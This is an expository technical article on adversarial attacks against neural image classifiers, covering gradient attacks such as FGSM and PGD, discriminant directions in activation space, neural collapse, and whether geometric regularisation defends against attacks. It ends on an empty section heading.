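# Adversarial Attacks, Discriminant Directions in Activation Space, and Geometric Regularisation as a Defence

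## Gradient attacks, activations and discriminant directions

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the network produce a wrong output. The best-known attacks target image classifiers. The attacker alters a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. Attackers usually compute the change from the network's gradients, the derivatives that measure how the output responds to each pixel.

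A neural network computes internal values, called activations, between its input and its output. Training arranges these so that inputs of different classes have activations in different regions. An attack might therefore work by pushing an image's activations from one region into another, along the direction that separates the two classes. If so, a network whose classes lie further apart should be harder to attack. Researchers have built defences on this reasoning, but several of its steps are less certain than they seem.

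### A classifier as a feature map and a linear layer

A deep classifier has two parts. Every layer except the last belongs to the feature map, a function h(x) that turns the input x (for an image, a list of pixel values) into a list of p numbers. The last layer is linear. For each class i it has a weight vector w_i and a single number b_i, the bias, and it computes a score:

z_i = w_i·h(x) + b_i

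The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The score z_i is the logit of class i, and the network returns the class with the highest logit. The softmax converts logits into probabilities without changing their order.

The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is an activation vector, and activation space is the vector space of all such lists at that layer. "Features" here means the activations at the last layer before the output, the h(x) of the formula. (Some of the literature on interpreting networks uses the word for concepts that a network represents, which is a different thing.)

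The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of points where z_i = z_j. In the activation space of the last layer, this boundary is flat and perpendicular to the vector w_j − w_i. The feature margin is the distance from an activation vector to this boundary, which equals (z_i − z_j) divided by the length of w_i − w_j. The input margin is the distance from the input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. The boundary is curved in pixel space because h is nonlinear, and no general formula converts a feature margin into an input margin.

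### How the attacks work and how researchers score them

An adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ that is close to an ordinary input x and that the network misclassifies, although a person would still give it the original label. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the change δ, as measured by a norm. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the customary budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 128/255 in L2 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The L∞ budget lets the attacker shift every colour value at once by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale. The L2 budget limits the combined change across the whole image, which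 the attacker may concentrate on a few pixels or spread over many.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. In both cases, the attacker is usually assumed to have white-box access, meaning knowledge of the architecture, the weights and anything else needed to compute gradients.

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

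x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y))

The loss L is the quantity that training minimises, and it is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. ∇_x L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, one number per pixel, and "sign" replaces each of those numbers with +1 or −1. The L∞ norm limits each pixel's change to ε separately, so, to a first approximation, the loss rises most when every pixel changes by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. This requires only one gradient computation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 and raised the error rate of a maxout network, a strong design of the time, to 89.4%. The method was designed to be fast, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it does not try to find the smallest perturbation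 that works.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^(t) + α · sign(∇_x L(x^(t), y)) )

Here t counts the steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For L∞, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. For L2, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length. A targeted version replaces y with the target label and subtracts the gradient term to lower the loss for that label. Su and colleagues ran ten steps of size 2/255 within the 8/255 budget, and report that attacks of this kind can bring the accuracy of a normally trained network to effectively 0%.

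Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This supports their conjecture but, as they acknowledge, does not prove it, because there might be isolated, much worse perturbations that gradient steps do not reach.

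Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A stronger attack may find adversarial examples that a weaker one misses, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. Gradient masking, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines as a defence's hiding of meaningful gradients, makes the overestimate worse. The attack fails because it has no gradient directions to follow, even though adversarial examples remain nearby.

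Researchers test defences with adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model (the agreed budget and access). Such attacks are easy to run badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing tools to circumvent thirteen published defences, although the inventors of almost all of them had already done an adaptive evaluation.

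### Three directions called discriminant

A discriminant direction is a direction in activation space along which two classes differ. At least three vectors fit this description. The average feature vector of class i is μ_i, and the within-class covariance Σ_W is the matrix that measures how features scatter around their class average.

The difference of means, μ_j − μ_i, runs from the centre of one class to the centre of the other and does not account for scatter. The Fisher direction, Σ_W⁻¹(μ_j − μ_i), comes from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which R. A. Fisher developed in 1936. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to coordinates in which the classes are noisy. Suppose two classes differ by the same amount in two uncorrelated coordinates, one of which varies widely within each class while the other hardly varies. The Fisher direction points almost entirely along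 the coordinate that hardly varies, whereas the difference of means weights both equally. The weight difference, w_j − w_i, is computed directly from the last layer's weights, without averaging over data. It is the direction in which z_j − z_i rises fastest per unit of movement.

The Fisher direction and the difference of means point the same way when the features scatter equally in all directions, because Σ_W is then a multiple of the identity matrix. In *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) use a linear change of coordinates to make the scatter equal, so that the coefficients of Fisher's discriminant between two classes are the difference of their means. In the original coordinates, the two vectors still differ.

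Whether the difference between two classes' weights matches the difference of means or the Fisher direction depends on how the last layer was trained. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, restate two earlier results for a last layer trained on fixed features. Webb and Lowe (1990) showed that under squared-error loss, the best weights are the class means, centred on the overall mean, times the inverse of the total covariance. This is nearly LDA, except that the total covariance includes the spread between classes as well as the spread within them. With two equally common classes, this changes only the length of the resulting vector, so the weight difference still points in the Fisher direction. With more classes, it can also change the vector's direction. Soudry and colleagues (2018) showed that under cross-entropy,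 the usual loss for classifiers, the weights tend to the maximum-margin solution for almost all separable data. This solution keeps the closest examples as far from the boundary as possible. It depends on those examples, and in general it matches neither the difference of means nor the Fisher direction. A finding that attacks follow "the discriminant direction" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which vector the researchers measured.

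### Neural collapse

Late in training, the picture can become much simpler. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven image datasets, and kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In this terminal phase they observed four tendencies, which they named neural collapse:

1. The features of each class gather at their class mean, so Σ_W shrinks towards zero.
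2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal, maximally wide angles. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron; the general figure is a simplex. With C classes the cosine between any two means tends to −1/(C − 1), which for ten classes is an angle of about 96 degrees.
3. The classifier weights line up with the centred class means, up to a common scale.
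4. The network ends up choosing whichever class mean lies nearest to the features.

If each w_i is proportional to its centred class mean, with the same constant for every class, then w_j − w_i is proportional to μ_j − μ_i, so the weight difference and the difference of means point in the same direction. The Fisher direction requires the inverse of Σ_W, which does not exist at full collapse because Σ_W is zero. Before full collapse, the Fisher direction depends on how the remaining within-class scatter is shaped, and it agrees with the other two only if that scatter is nearly equal in all directions.

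Real networks approach this state without necessarily reaching it. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is gradual, with signs of it before the terminal phase begins. Papyan and colleagues saw scatter vanish among training images, whereas researchers normally measure robust accuracy on test images. A perfect simplex for C classes also needs at least C − 1 dimensions, a condition that *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists among the obstacles for language models, whose "classes" are the possible next tokens. Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions to separate them in. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give these figures in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* to show how common such crowding is. ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes and 512 features also have too few dimensions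 for a perfect simplex.

### Three claims

The hypothesis that adversarial attacks work through class geometry combines three claims: that attacks move activations along discriminant directions, that this movement causes the misclassification, and that regularising the geometry defends against it. The first could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

The movement claim is that gradient attacks shift activations along a discriminant direction. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an early version to explain why one perturbation fools many models. They argued that perturbations are "highly aligned with the weight vectors" and that models trained on the same task learn similar weights. Part of the claim is true by definition. If an attack changes the label from i to j, then z_j − z_i has gone from negative to positive, so the features must have moved some distance in the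 direction w_j − w_i. Experiments need to measure what proportion of the movement lies in that direction, and whether the proportion is similar for the difference of means, for the Fisher direction, or at earlier layers.

Alignment can be expected to be imperfect because the attacker controls pixels, not features. If an attacker raises z_j − z_i directly under an L2 budget, the gradient with respect to the features is w_j − w_i, but the gradient with respect to the pixels is Jᵀ(w_j − w_i), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. A small step along the pixel gradient moves the features in the direction JJᵀ(w_j − w_i). Unless JJᵀ preserves the direction of w_j − w_i, this movement tilts towards the directions the network amplifies most. J also changes over many steps. Mądry and colleagues found perturbations whose inner product with the original gradient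 was negative, and successful perturbations of one image that were at nearly 90 degrees to each other. So no single direction in pixel space accounts for the attacks, though very different pixel changes could still move the features in similar ways.

The causal claim is that attacks succeed because of this movement. For the weight difference at the last layer, this is again arithmetic, since no other component of the features' movement affects z_j − z_i. Elsewhere, showing that an attack is aligned with a class direction is not enough. The test is to remove the movement along that direction and see whether the attack still works. An attack might instead follow a few strong directions because the network amplifies them, and any overlap with a class direction would then be a side effect. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 100 attacks on an ordinary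 network with 100 on a compressible one, in which a few strong directions dominate the weights. Attacks on the ordinary network spread over all twenty of the directions examined, while attacks on the compressible network concentrated on a few strong ones.

The defence claim is that changing the geometry stops the attacks. Pang and colleagues gave this claim a theoretical basis. They showed that, for classes that form Gaussian clouds of equal shape, the expected distance from an example to the LDA boundary grows with the separation of the class means, and that a simplex makes the smallest separation as large as possible. Papyan and colleagues reported that networks became harder to fool during the terminal phase, as measured by the size of the smallest perturbation found relative to the size of the image. This measure rose by 0.2452 on average but by only 0.0252 in the median case, so a few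 combinations of network and dataset account for most of the gain. Su and colleagues found that targeted attacks move features almost exactly to the mean of the target class, so they doubt that collapse protects a network at all.

Distance between classes in activation space is by itself a poor guide to robustness. If every feature is multiplied by ten and the weights applied to the features are divided by ten, the class means move ten times as far apart, but the logits stay the same and every attack works as before. The Fisher ratio, the spread between classes divided by the spread within them, is unaffected by this rescaling because both spreads grow together. But it measures the spread of ordinary inputs, and adversarial examples are constructed to land where ordinary inputs do not. An attacker with white-box access can also respond to a defence that rearranges the classes by computing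 new gradients on the defended network. If the movement and causal claims are right, those gradients lead along the new discriminant directions. Rearranging the classes helps only if it enlarges the input margin, the smallest change in pixels that changes the predicted class.

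## Linear classifiers, where the attack direction can be calculated

A linear classifier's weights act directly on the input, so the feature map is h(x) = x, activation space is input space, and the feature margin equals the input margin. An attacker can find the best perturbation with a short calculation, whereas attacking a deep network requires a step-by-step search for a good one.

### The smallest perturbation that changes the label

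With two classes, the classifier needs only one score, s(x) = w·x + b, whose sign decides the label. The vector w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and b is the difference between their biases. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the input, and the label flips when that change has the opposite sign to s(x) and a larger magnitude.

Under an L2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change. The size of w·δ is at most ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂, and it reaches this limit only when δ is parallel to w. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is therefore

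δ = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖₂²

and its length is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

For an input with a positive score, the best perturbation under an L∞ budget is δ = −ε · sign(w), which moves every coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its weight. For a negative score, the perturbation is the opposite. The score changes by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the label flips once ε exceeds |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁. Because the loss gradient of a linear classifier is always a multiple of w, FGSM produces this perturbation in one step, and the extra steps of PGD don't improve it.

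An L2 attack on a linear classifier therefore moves the input exactly along the weight difference w, which need not match the Fisher direction or the difference of means. An optimal L∞ attack can be only partly aligned with w, because the sign function discards the sizes of the weights. The cosine between sign(w) and w is ‖w‖₁ / (√n ‖w‖₂) for n coordinates, which is about 0.8 if the weights are normally distributed around zero and lower if a few weights dominate.

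Goodfellow and colleagues took the L∞ formula as an explanation of adversarial examples in general. If the weights have average magnitude m, the score changes by εmn, which grows with the number of coordinates n even though no single coordinate changes by more than ε. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the ordinary score w·x grows with n as well. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier fitted to have a wide margin, at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations that fooled them were equally visible. The objection holds when extra pixels repeat the same signal, as they do in an enlarged image. Dimension does matter if the pixels vary independently, because their contributions to w·x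 partly cancel while the attacker's changes all add up.

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The SVM ignores the noisy half, so an attacker who moves an image from the black class far enough along the weight vector w turns its right half white and produces a genuine member of the other class. Linearity alone therefore does not make a classifier vulnerable, because vulnerability also depends on the direction of w.

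### A worked example

Suppose each input consists of two numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes, one centred on μ = (1, 0.1) and the other on −μ = (−1, −0.1). Within each class, the two coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 0.05 in the second.

The difference of the class means is (2, 0.2), so the means are much further apart in the first coordinate, but the second separates the classes better. Each mean lies one standard deviation from the midpoint in the first coordinate and two in the second. Dividing each entry of the difference by that coordinate's variance, 1 and 0.0025, gives the Fisher direction (2, 80), which is about 83 degrees from the difference of means.

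For a classifier with weights w and b = 0, the accuracy under an L2 budget ε is

Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₂) / √(wᵀΣw) )

where Σ is the within-class covariance and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Without an attack, the Fisher classifier is right 98.7% of the time, which is the best that any classifier can do on this problem, and the difference-of-means classifier is right 84.4% of the time. But the Fisher boundary passes within 0.125 of each class mean, whereas the other boundary is 1.005 away. At a budget of 0.2, robust accuracy is about 9% for the Fisher classifier and 79% for the difference of means.

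The attack on the Fisher classifier moves the second coordinate by 0.2, which equals the gap between the class means in that coordinate, and barely changes the first. A typical input at (1, 0.1) ends up near (1, −0.1), where its first coordinate still fits its own class but its second is typical of the other. Moving the first coordinate from one class mean to the other would take a perturbation of size 2.

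The Fisher direction maximises the difference between class means relative to the scatter within classes, but the attacker is limited by the absolute size of the perturbation. A coordinate that hardly varies within each class can separate the classes well even if their means differ very little in it, and an attacker can reverse that difference with a small perturbation. The best discriminant for ordinary inputs can therefore be among the easiest to attack.

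### Attacks that carry over to other classifiers

An attacker who does not know a classifier's weights can compute a perturbation on another classifier and use it against the first. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of such attacks to the classifiers having similar weights, but *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves a result for linear classifiers that requires much less similarity.

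Take a training set that some linear boundary separates perfectly, with labels y_i = ±1, and let w* be the unit weight vector of the maximum-margin classifier. Standard SVM theory gives w* = Σ α_i y_i x_i, where no α_i is negative and Σ α_i y_i = 0. Let w and b belong to any other linear classifier that separates the same data, with a smallest score margin γ. Then

w·w* = Σ α_i y_i (w·x_i + b) ≥ γ Σ α_i > 0

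(Adding b changes nothing because Σ α_i y_i = 0.) Every separating classifier therefore has a weight vector at an acute angle to w*, so moving an input far enough along w*, away from its own class, changes its label under all of them. Moving it along one classifier's own weight vector may not change its label under the others. For example, Charles and colleagues draw two classifiers that separate the same points, where moving along the weight vector of either one never crosses the boundary of the other.

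The result extends to two classifiers trained on independent samples from the same distribution, even if the samples are not separable. With high probability, a single direction works against both classifiers on a large part of both training sets, provided that each classifier is confidently right on more than half of its own data and that weights and inputs are not too large. A version of the result also holds for more than two classes.

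These theorems put no useful limit on how far the attacker has to move. In the worked example, the Fisher and difference-of-means weight vectors also form an acute angle, even though the classes overlap and so the separable-data theorem does not apply. An attacker who starts at a class mean and moves along the Fisher direction crosses the Fisher boundary after a distance of 0.125, but has to move about 8.1 to cross the difference-of-means boundary. Such a shared direction explains why attacks can transfer between dissimilar classifiers, but it does not explain why small attacks transfer.

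### The best direction for a given budget

Neither classifier in the example is the best possible under attack. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, show that for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance, some linear classifier achieves the lowest possible error under attack. This holds for L2, L∞ and any other convex budget that is symmetric about zero. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that, in its Gaussian setting, for every classifier there is a linear one whose clean and robust errors are both no higher.

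Bhagoji and colleagues prove optimality by pairing the classifier with an attack. The attacker moves every input of one class by the same vector −z and every input of the other by +z, which brings the class means closer together. The best response is the Fisher direction for the shifted means, Σ⁻¹(μ − z). For L2 budgets, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, writes this direction as

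w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε

and credits Bhagoji and colleagues, among others, with closely related results. Adding τ to every variance stops small variances from producing huge weights. With no attacker, τ is zero and w is the Fisher direction. As the budget grows, τ grows too, and w turns towards the difference of means. Applying the formula to the worked example gives these values:

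| L2 budget | Robust accuracy, Fisher | Robust accuracy, difference of means | Robust accuracy, best direction | Clean accuracy, best direction | Angle between best direction and difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 84.4% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 83° |
| 0.05 | 91.0% | 83.1% | 92.1% | 98.3% | 81° |
| 0.1 | 67.2% | 81.8% | 83.5% | 89.5% | 64° |
| 0.2 | 9.0% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 85.5% | 24° |

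The best direction barely moves at first, then turns quickly once the budget passes about 0.1, the distance from the midpoint to each class mean in the second coordinate. At a budget of 0.2, the optimal shift z is about (0.174, 0.099). It cancels nearly all of the class difference in the second coordinate and uses the rest of the budget on the first. The classifier that does best at this budget loses 13 percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs. Turning all the way to the difference of means would lower accuracy further, on both clean and attacked inputs.

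Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their model, training estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, and the resulting classifier follows the Fisher direction. They argue that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the classifier's Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which measures steps in standard deviations, and the L2 norm used for the attacker's budget. In the worked example, a step of 0.2 is four standard deviations in the second coordinate but only a fifth of one in the first.

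Their first theorem gives the extra loss that an attacker can cause. If Σ is diagonal, a coordinate with variance σ² contributes

(Cσ² / (Cσ² − 1))² − 1

where C sets the attacker's penalty for large perturbations. This grows without limit as σ² falls towards 1/C. For a fixed total variance, the sum over all coordinates is smallest when the variances are equal, in which case the Fisher direction and the difference of means coincide. The loss here is the negative log-likelihood, and the formula does not contain μ. It measures how improbable the attacker can make an input look for its own class, which is related to misclassification but is not the error rate.

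The second theorem describes adversarial training on the same model. The estimated mean stays correct, but the estimated covariance becomes

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where λ shrinks as the budget grows. The identity matrix I takes up an increasing share of Σ_r, so the classifier turns away from the Fisher direction and towards the difference of means, as it does in Kumano's formula. The theorem covers budgets up to some limit, and it concerns a slightly relaxed version of the training problem that becomes exact as the dimension grows.

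A third theorem shows that, in the worst case over all possible means, the robust classifier's gradient lies at a smaller angle to the difference of means than the vulnerable classifier's gradient does. This complicates any search for discriminant directions in attacks, because in this setting close alignment between an L2 attack and the difference of means is a sign of a robust classifier. Attacks on a vulnerable classifier point in a different direction.

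### Accuracy or overfitting

In the Gaussian account, a classifier becomes vulnerable by using informative low-variance directions. Tanay and Griffin had earlier considered another possibility, that a classifier may rely on low-variance directions without gaining any accuracy on new inputs. They measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between the classifier's weights and the difference between the class means, assuming that the boundary passes near the midpoint between the classes. Tilting the boundary towards a direction in which the data hardly vary increases this angle but changes few labels. In one of their calculations, with a variance ratio of one to a million, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees relabels only 0.2% of the data.

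Some tilting improves accuracy. In the worked example, the Fisher classifier is tilted by 83 degrees, and every degree improves its accuracy on clean inputs. Tanay and Griffin distinguish this useful tilt from tilting beyond the angle of the most accurate classifier, which only fits chance patterns in the training set. They trained SVMs on MNIST 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation, the penalty that discourages large weights. The angle between the weight vector and the difference of means was about 4 degrees with the strongest penalty and about 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. With weaker regularisation, training error approached zero while test error rose, so the additional tilt made the classifier less accurate as well as easier to attack.

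The perturbations that fooled the overfitted SVMs were faint and looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks, so Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that adversarial examples for deep networks also come from overfitting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) similarly conjectures that adversarial training works by removing this tilt along low-variance directions.

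An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that overfitting is not the whole explanation. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a wrong class by a fixed rule, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match, so every label in the new training set looked wrong to a person. A second network trained on these images still classified 43.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must have contained real information about the classes, because the second network could not have learned to classify new images from accidents of the first network's training. There may also be other causes, and Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran has constructed adversarial examples that contain no such information.

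More data would not remove the vulnerability in the Gaussian model either. Kumano studies linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models, that learn to classify from examples in their input. Even with unlimited data, ordinary training leaves their robust accuracy a fixed amount below the best achievable, unless the class means differ only along directions that share the same variance. In that case, the Fisher direction and the difference of means point the same way.

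Whether a defence reduces accuracy therefore depends on how informative the attacked direction is about the label. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) work this out in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, for a model in which inputs form a single Gaussian cloud and the true label depends, with some noise, on the input's position along a fixed vector called the teacher. They let the attacker move inputs further in some directions than in others, and split the error under attack into the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but the attacker can cause it to misclassify.

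If the attack is strongest in directions at right angles to the teacher, enough adversarial training brings the boundary error down to zero without reducing accuracy, because the classifier can stop using directions that carry no information about the label. If the attack is strongest along the teacher, the classifier cannot ignore that direction without losing accuracy, and an intermediate strength of adversarial training gives the lowest total error. If the classifier tilts only because it overfits, the first case should apply. It does not apply to the second coordinate of the worked example, which provides most of the clean accuracy.

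Tanner and colleagues also compare ways of distributing protection when one group of coordinates is more robust than another. Protecting the weaker group more heavily reduces the boundary error but raises the clean error. If the attack budget is small enough, the reduction outweighs the increase. Protecting all coordinates equally also works well, since those with large margins are hardly affected. When there is only one kind of coordinate and data is abundant, adversarial training brings no benefit, because there are no weaker coordinates for the classifier to rely on less.

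Regularisation can also fail because it is applied in the wrong coordinates. Tanay and Griffin repeated their MNIST experiment after whitening the data, a linear change of coordinates that gives every direction the same variance. They again tuned the regularisation for accuracy and reached a test error of 1.5%, but when converted back to pixels, the weight vector was at practically 90 degrees to the difference of means. Perturbations of around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to change the label. This case was extreme because numerical error left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified them. The underlying problem is general, because the difference of means in whitened coordinates corresponds to the Fisher direction in the original ones. A penalty that favours the difference of means after whitening therefore pushes the classifier towards the Fisher direction.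 Pang and colleagues' Max-Mahalanobis theorem also measures distance after equalising the scatter, so a margin that is wide by that measure may be narrow in pixels.

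## Where attacks move the activations of image classifiers

In a linear classifier, input space and activation space are the same, so an attack moves the input and the activations in the same direction. In a deep image classifier, the attacker changes the pixels, and the layers turn that into a change in the features. The pixel change and the feature change can point in quite different directions, depending on how the layers stretch the space.

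### Why some alignment is guaranteed

Write v for the weight difference w_j − w_i, and recall that J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, a small L2 step of η times the pixel gradient Jᵀv moves the features by

Δh ≈ η JJᵀv

The overlap between this movement and the weight difference is v·Δh = η‖Jᵀv‖₂², which is positive unless the gradient is zero. The same is true of the sign-based step of FGSM, where the overlap is ε‖Jᵀv‖₁. A positive cosine between the features' movement and the weight difference therefore confirms little beyond the chain rule.

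Even a fairly large cosine can be weak evidence for the movement claim. Suppose JJᵀ has eigenvalues 100 and 1 in two feature dimensions, so that the network amplifies pixel changes ten times as strongly in the first dimension as in the second. If the unit weight difference is (0.6, 0.8), the features move in the direction (60, 0.8). The cosine of this direction with the first axis is above 0.999, so the features move almost entirely in the direction that the network amplifies most. Its cosine with the weight difference is still 0.61, which might look like moderate support for the movement claim. With these eigenvalues, the cosine is at least 0.19 for any weight difference.

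A fair test needs several baselines, the simplest of which is random noise of the same size as the attack. Such noise is as likely to move the features against v as along it. It can't rule out the case just described, so researchers also have to compare the movement with the top singular directions of J in activation space, which are the directions of strongest amplification. They could also aim the same gradient attack at a random direction in activation space. By the same algebra, the movement would overlap positively with that direction too, so only the extra overlap for class directions would be related to classes. In a network that had 512 features but amplified just ten directions, all equally, the cosine between the movement and its target would typically be about 0.14 for a random target and 1 for a weight difference lying within those ten directions.

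The formula applies to one small step on one logit difference. An untargeted attack on the cross-entropy loss instead follows a mixture of weight differences, in which each wrong class counts in proportion to its current probability. J also changes as the image changes, so later steps may move the activations in a different direction.

### Fisher information is not Fisher's discriminant

Another way to look for important directions is to find which small movements of the activations change the predictions most. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026), a study of privacy in language models, measures this with the Fisher information F of an activation vector. F is the average of g gᵀ over the labels, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities, where g is the gradient of a label's log-probability with respect to the activations. If the activations move by a small Δh, the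 predictions change by about ½ Δhᵀ F Δh in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

For two classes, the calculation at the last layer is short. Let p be the probability of class j. The gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p)v for class j and −pv for class i, so

F = p(1 − p)² vvᵀ + (1 − p)p² vvᵀ = p(1 − p) vvᵀ

This matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is v. The direction of greatest Fisher information is therefore the direction of the weight difference, so showing that attacks follow one also shows that they follow the other. The factor p(1 − p) affects only the scale, and is 0.25 on the decision boundary and about 0.01 when the network is 99% confident. With C classes, F can have up to C − 1 important directions, but it stays close to the two-class formula if two classes have nearly all the probability.

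Fisher's discriminant depends on the class means and the scatter of the data around them, whereas Fisher information depends on the network's weights and its predictions at a single point. The eigenvector v matches Fisher's discriminant direction only if training has set the last layer's weights so that the two align.

### Where attacked images end up

Su and colleagues made some of the most direct measurements of where attacks move features. They trained two convolutional networks, a VGG and a ResNet-18, for 400 epochs, long past zero training error, so that the features of the training images collapsed into a simplex. They then attacked those images and measured the collapse again.

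After untargeted attacks, Su and colleagues no longer found the simplex when they grouped the images by true label. Gaussian noise with the same variance as the attack barely changed the measurements, so the size of the perturbation was not the cause. Much of the simplex structure returned when they regrouped the attacked images by the label that the network now gave them. The average of each group lay at a small angle to the clean mean of that class, although the averages varied in length. They call this "cluster leaping" and point out that the attack does not require it, since an untargeted attack only has to move the features away from the weight vector of the right class. The features could have ended up far from every class.

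Untargeted attacks send very different numbers of images to different classes, which distorts measurements that assume classes of equal size. The experiments therefore also included targeted attacks in a circle, from each class to the next, and every attack succeeded. The average activations of the attacked images pointed almost exactly towards the clean means of the target classes and kept the simplex's equal angles, but their lengths were unequal and the images within each group stayed scattered. The attacked features therefore match the target class mean only in direction, and only on average. Individual images may deviate a good deal more, because their deviations partly cancel in the average.

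The shape of the decision regions explains the unequal lengths. Park, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*, found that each class occupies a cone around the origin of feature space. They moved correctly classified features towards the origin in 100 equal steps, for four architectures on three datasets. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the label stayed the same on average until step 98 or later. The last layer's biases are close to zero and its weight vectors have similar lengths, so the angles between the features and the weight vectors determine the label. An attack therefore has to change the direction of the features, but can leave them at any length.

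An attack can change the label without turning the features all the way to the target class mean. In a ten-class simplex, two class means are 96 degrees apart, so the boundary between them is about 48 degrees from each. PGD probably overshoots this boundary because it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. An attack that stopped at the boundary would leave the features roughly halfway between the two means, so the match with the target mean partly reflects how long the attack runs.

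The experiment also leaves unclear which discriminant direction the attacks follow, because in a collapsed network the weight difference and the difference of means coincide, and the Fisher direction is barely defined. Su and colleagues used the noise baseline but did not compare the movement with the directions that the network amplifies most. Their results are for training images, whereas a normally trained network's features collapse much less on test images.

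Attacks appear to move activations towards the wrong class only in the later layers of the network. At early layers, attacked images clustered by true class as well as clean ones did. A classifier that picks the nearest class mean at an early layer labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, while the full network labelled practically none correctly. This does not show that the early layers are robust, because the attacker targeted the final output and could have targeted the early-layer classifier instead.

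After adversarial training, the clean and attacked features of the training images both collapsed and formed the same simplex, though the attacked features were more scattered. Attacks no longer moved the features of these images from one class mean to another. On test images, where robust accuracy was below 40%, the attacked features still formed no simplex.

Su and colleagues repeated the experiment with TRADES, a 2019 method that trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the predictions for an image and its attacked version differ. TRADES also produces robust networks, but their features stayed about ten times as far from collapse as those of adversarially trained networks. A simplex is therefore not necessary for robustness, nor is it sufficient, since the normally trained networks had one and were not robust.

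### Distances to the boundary in pixel space

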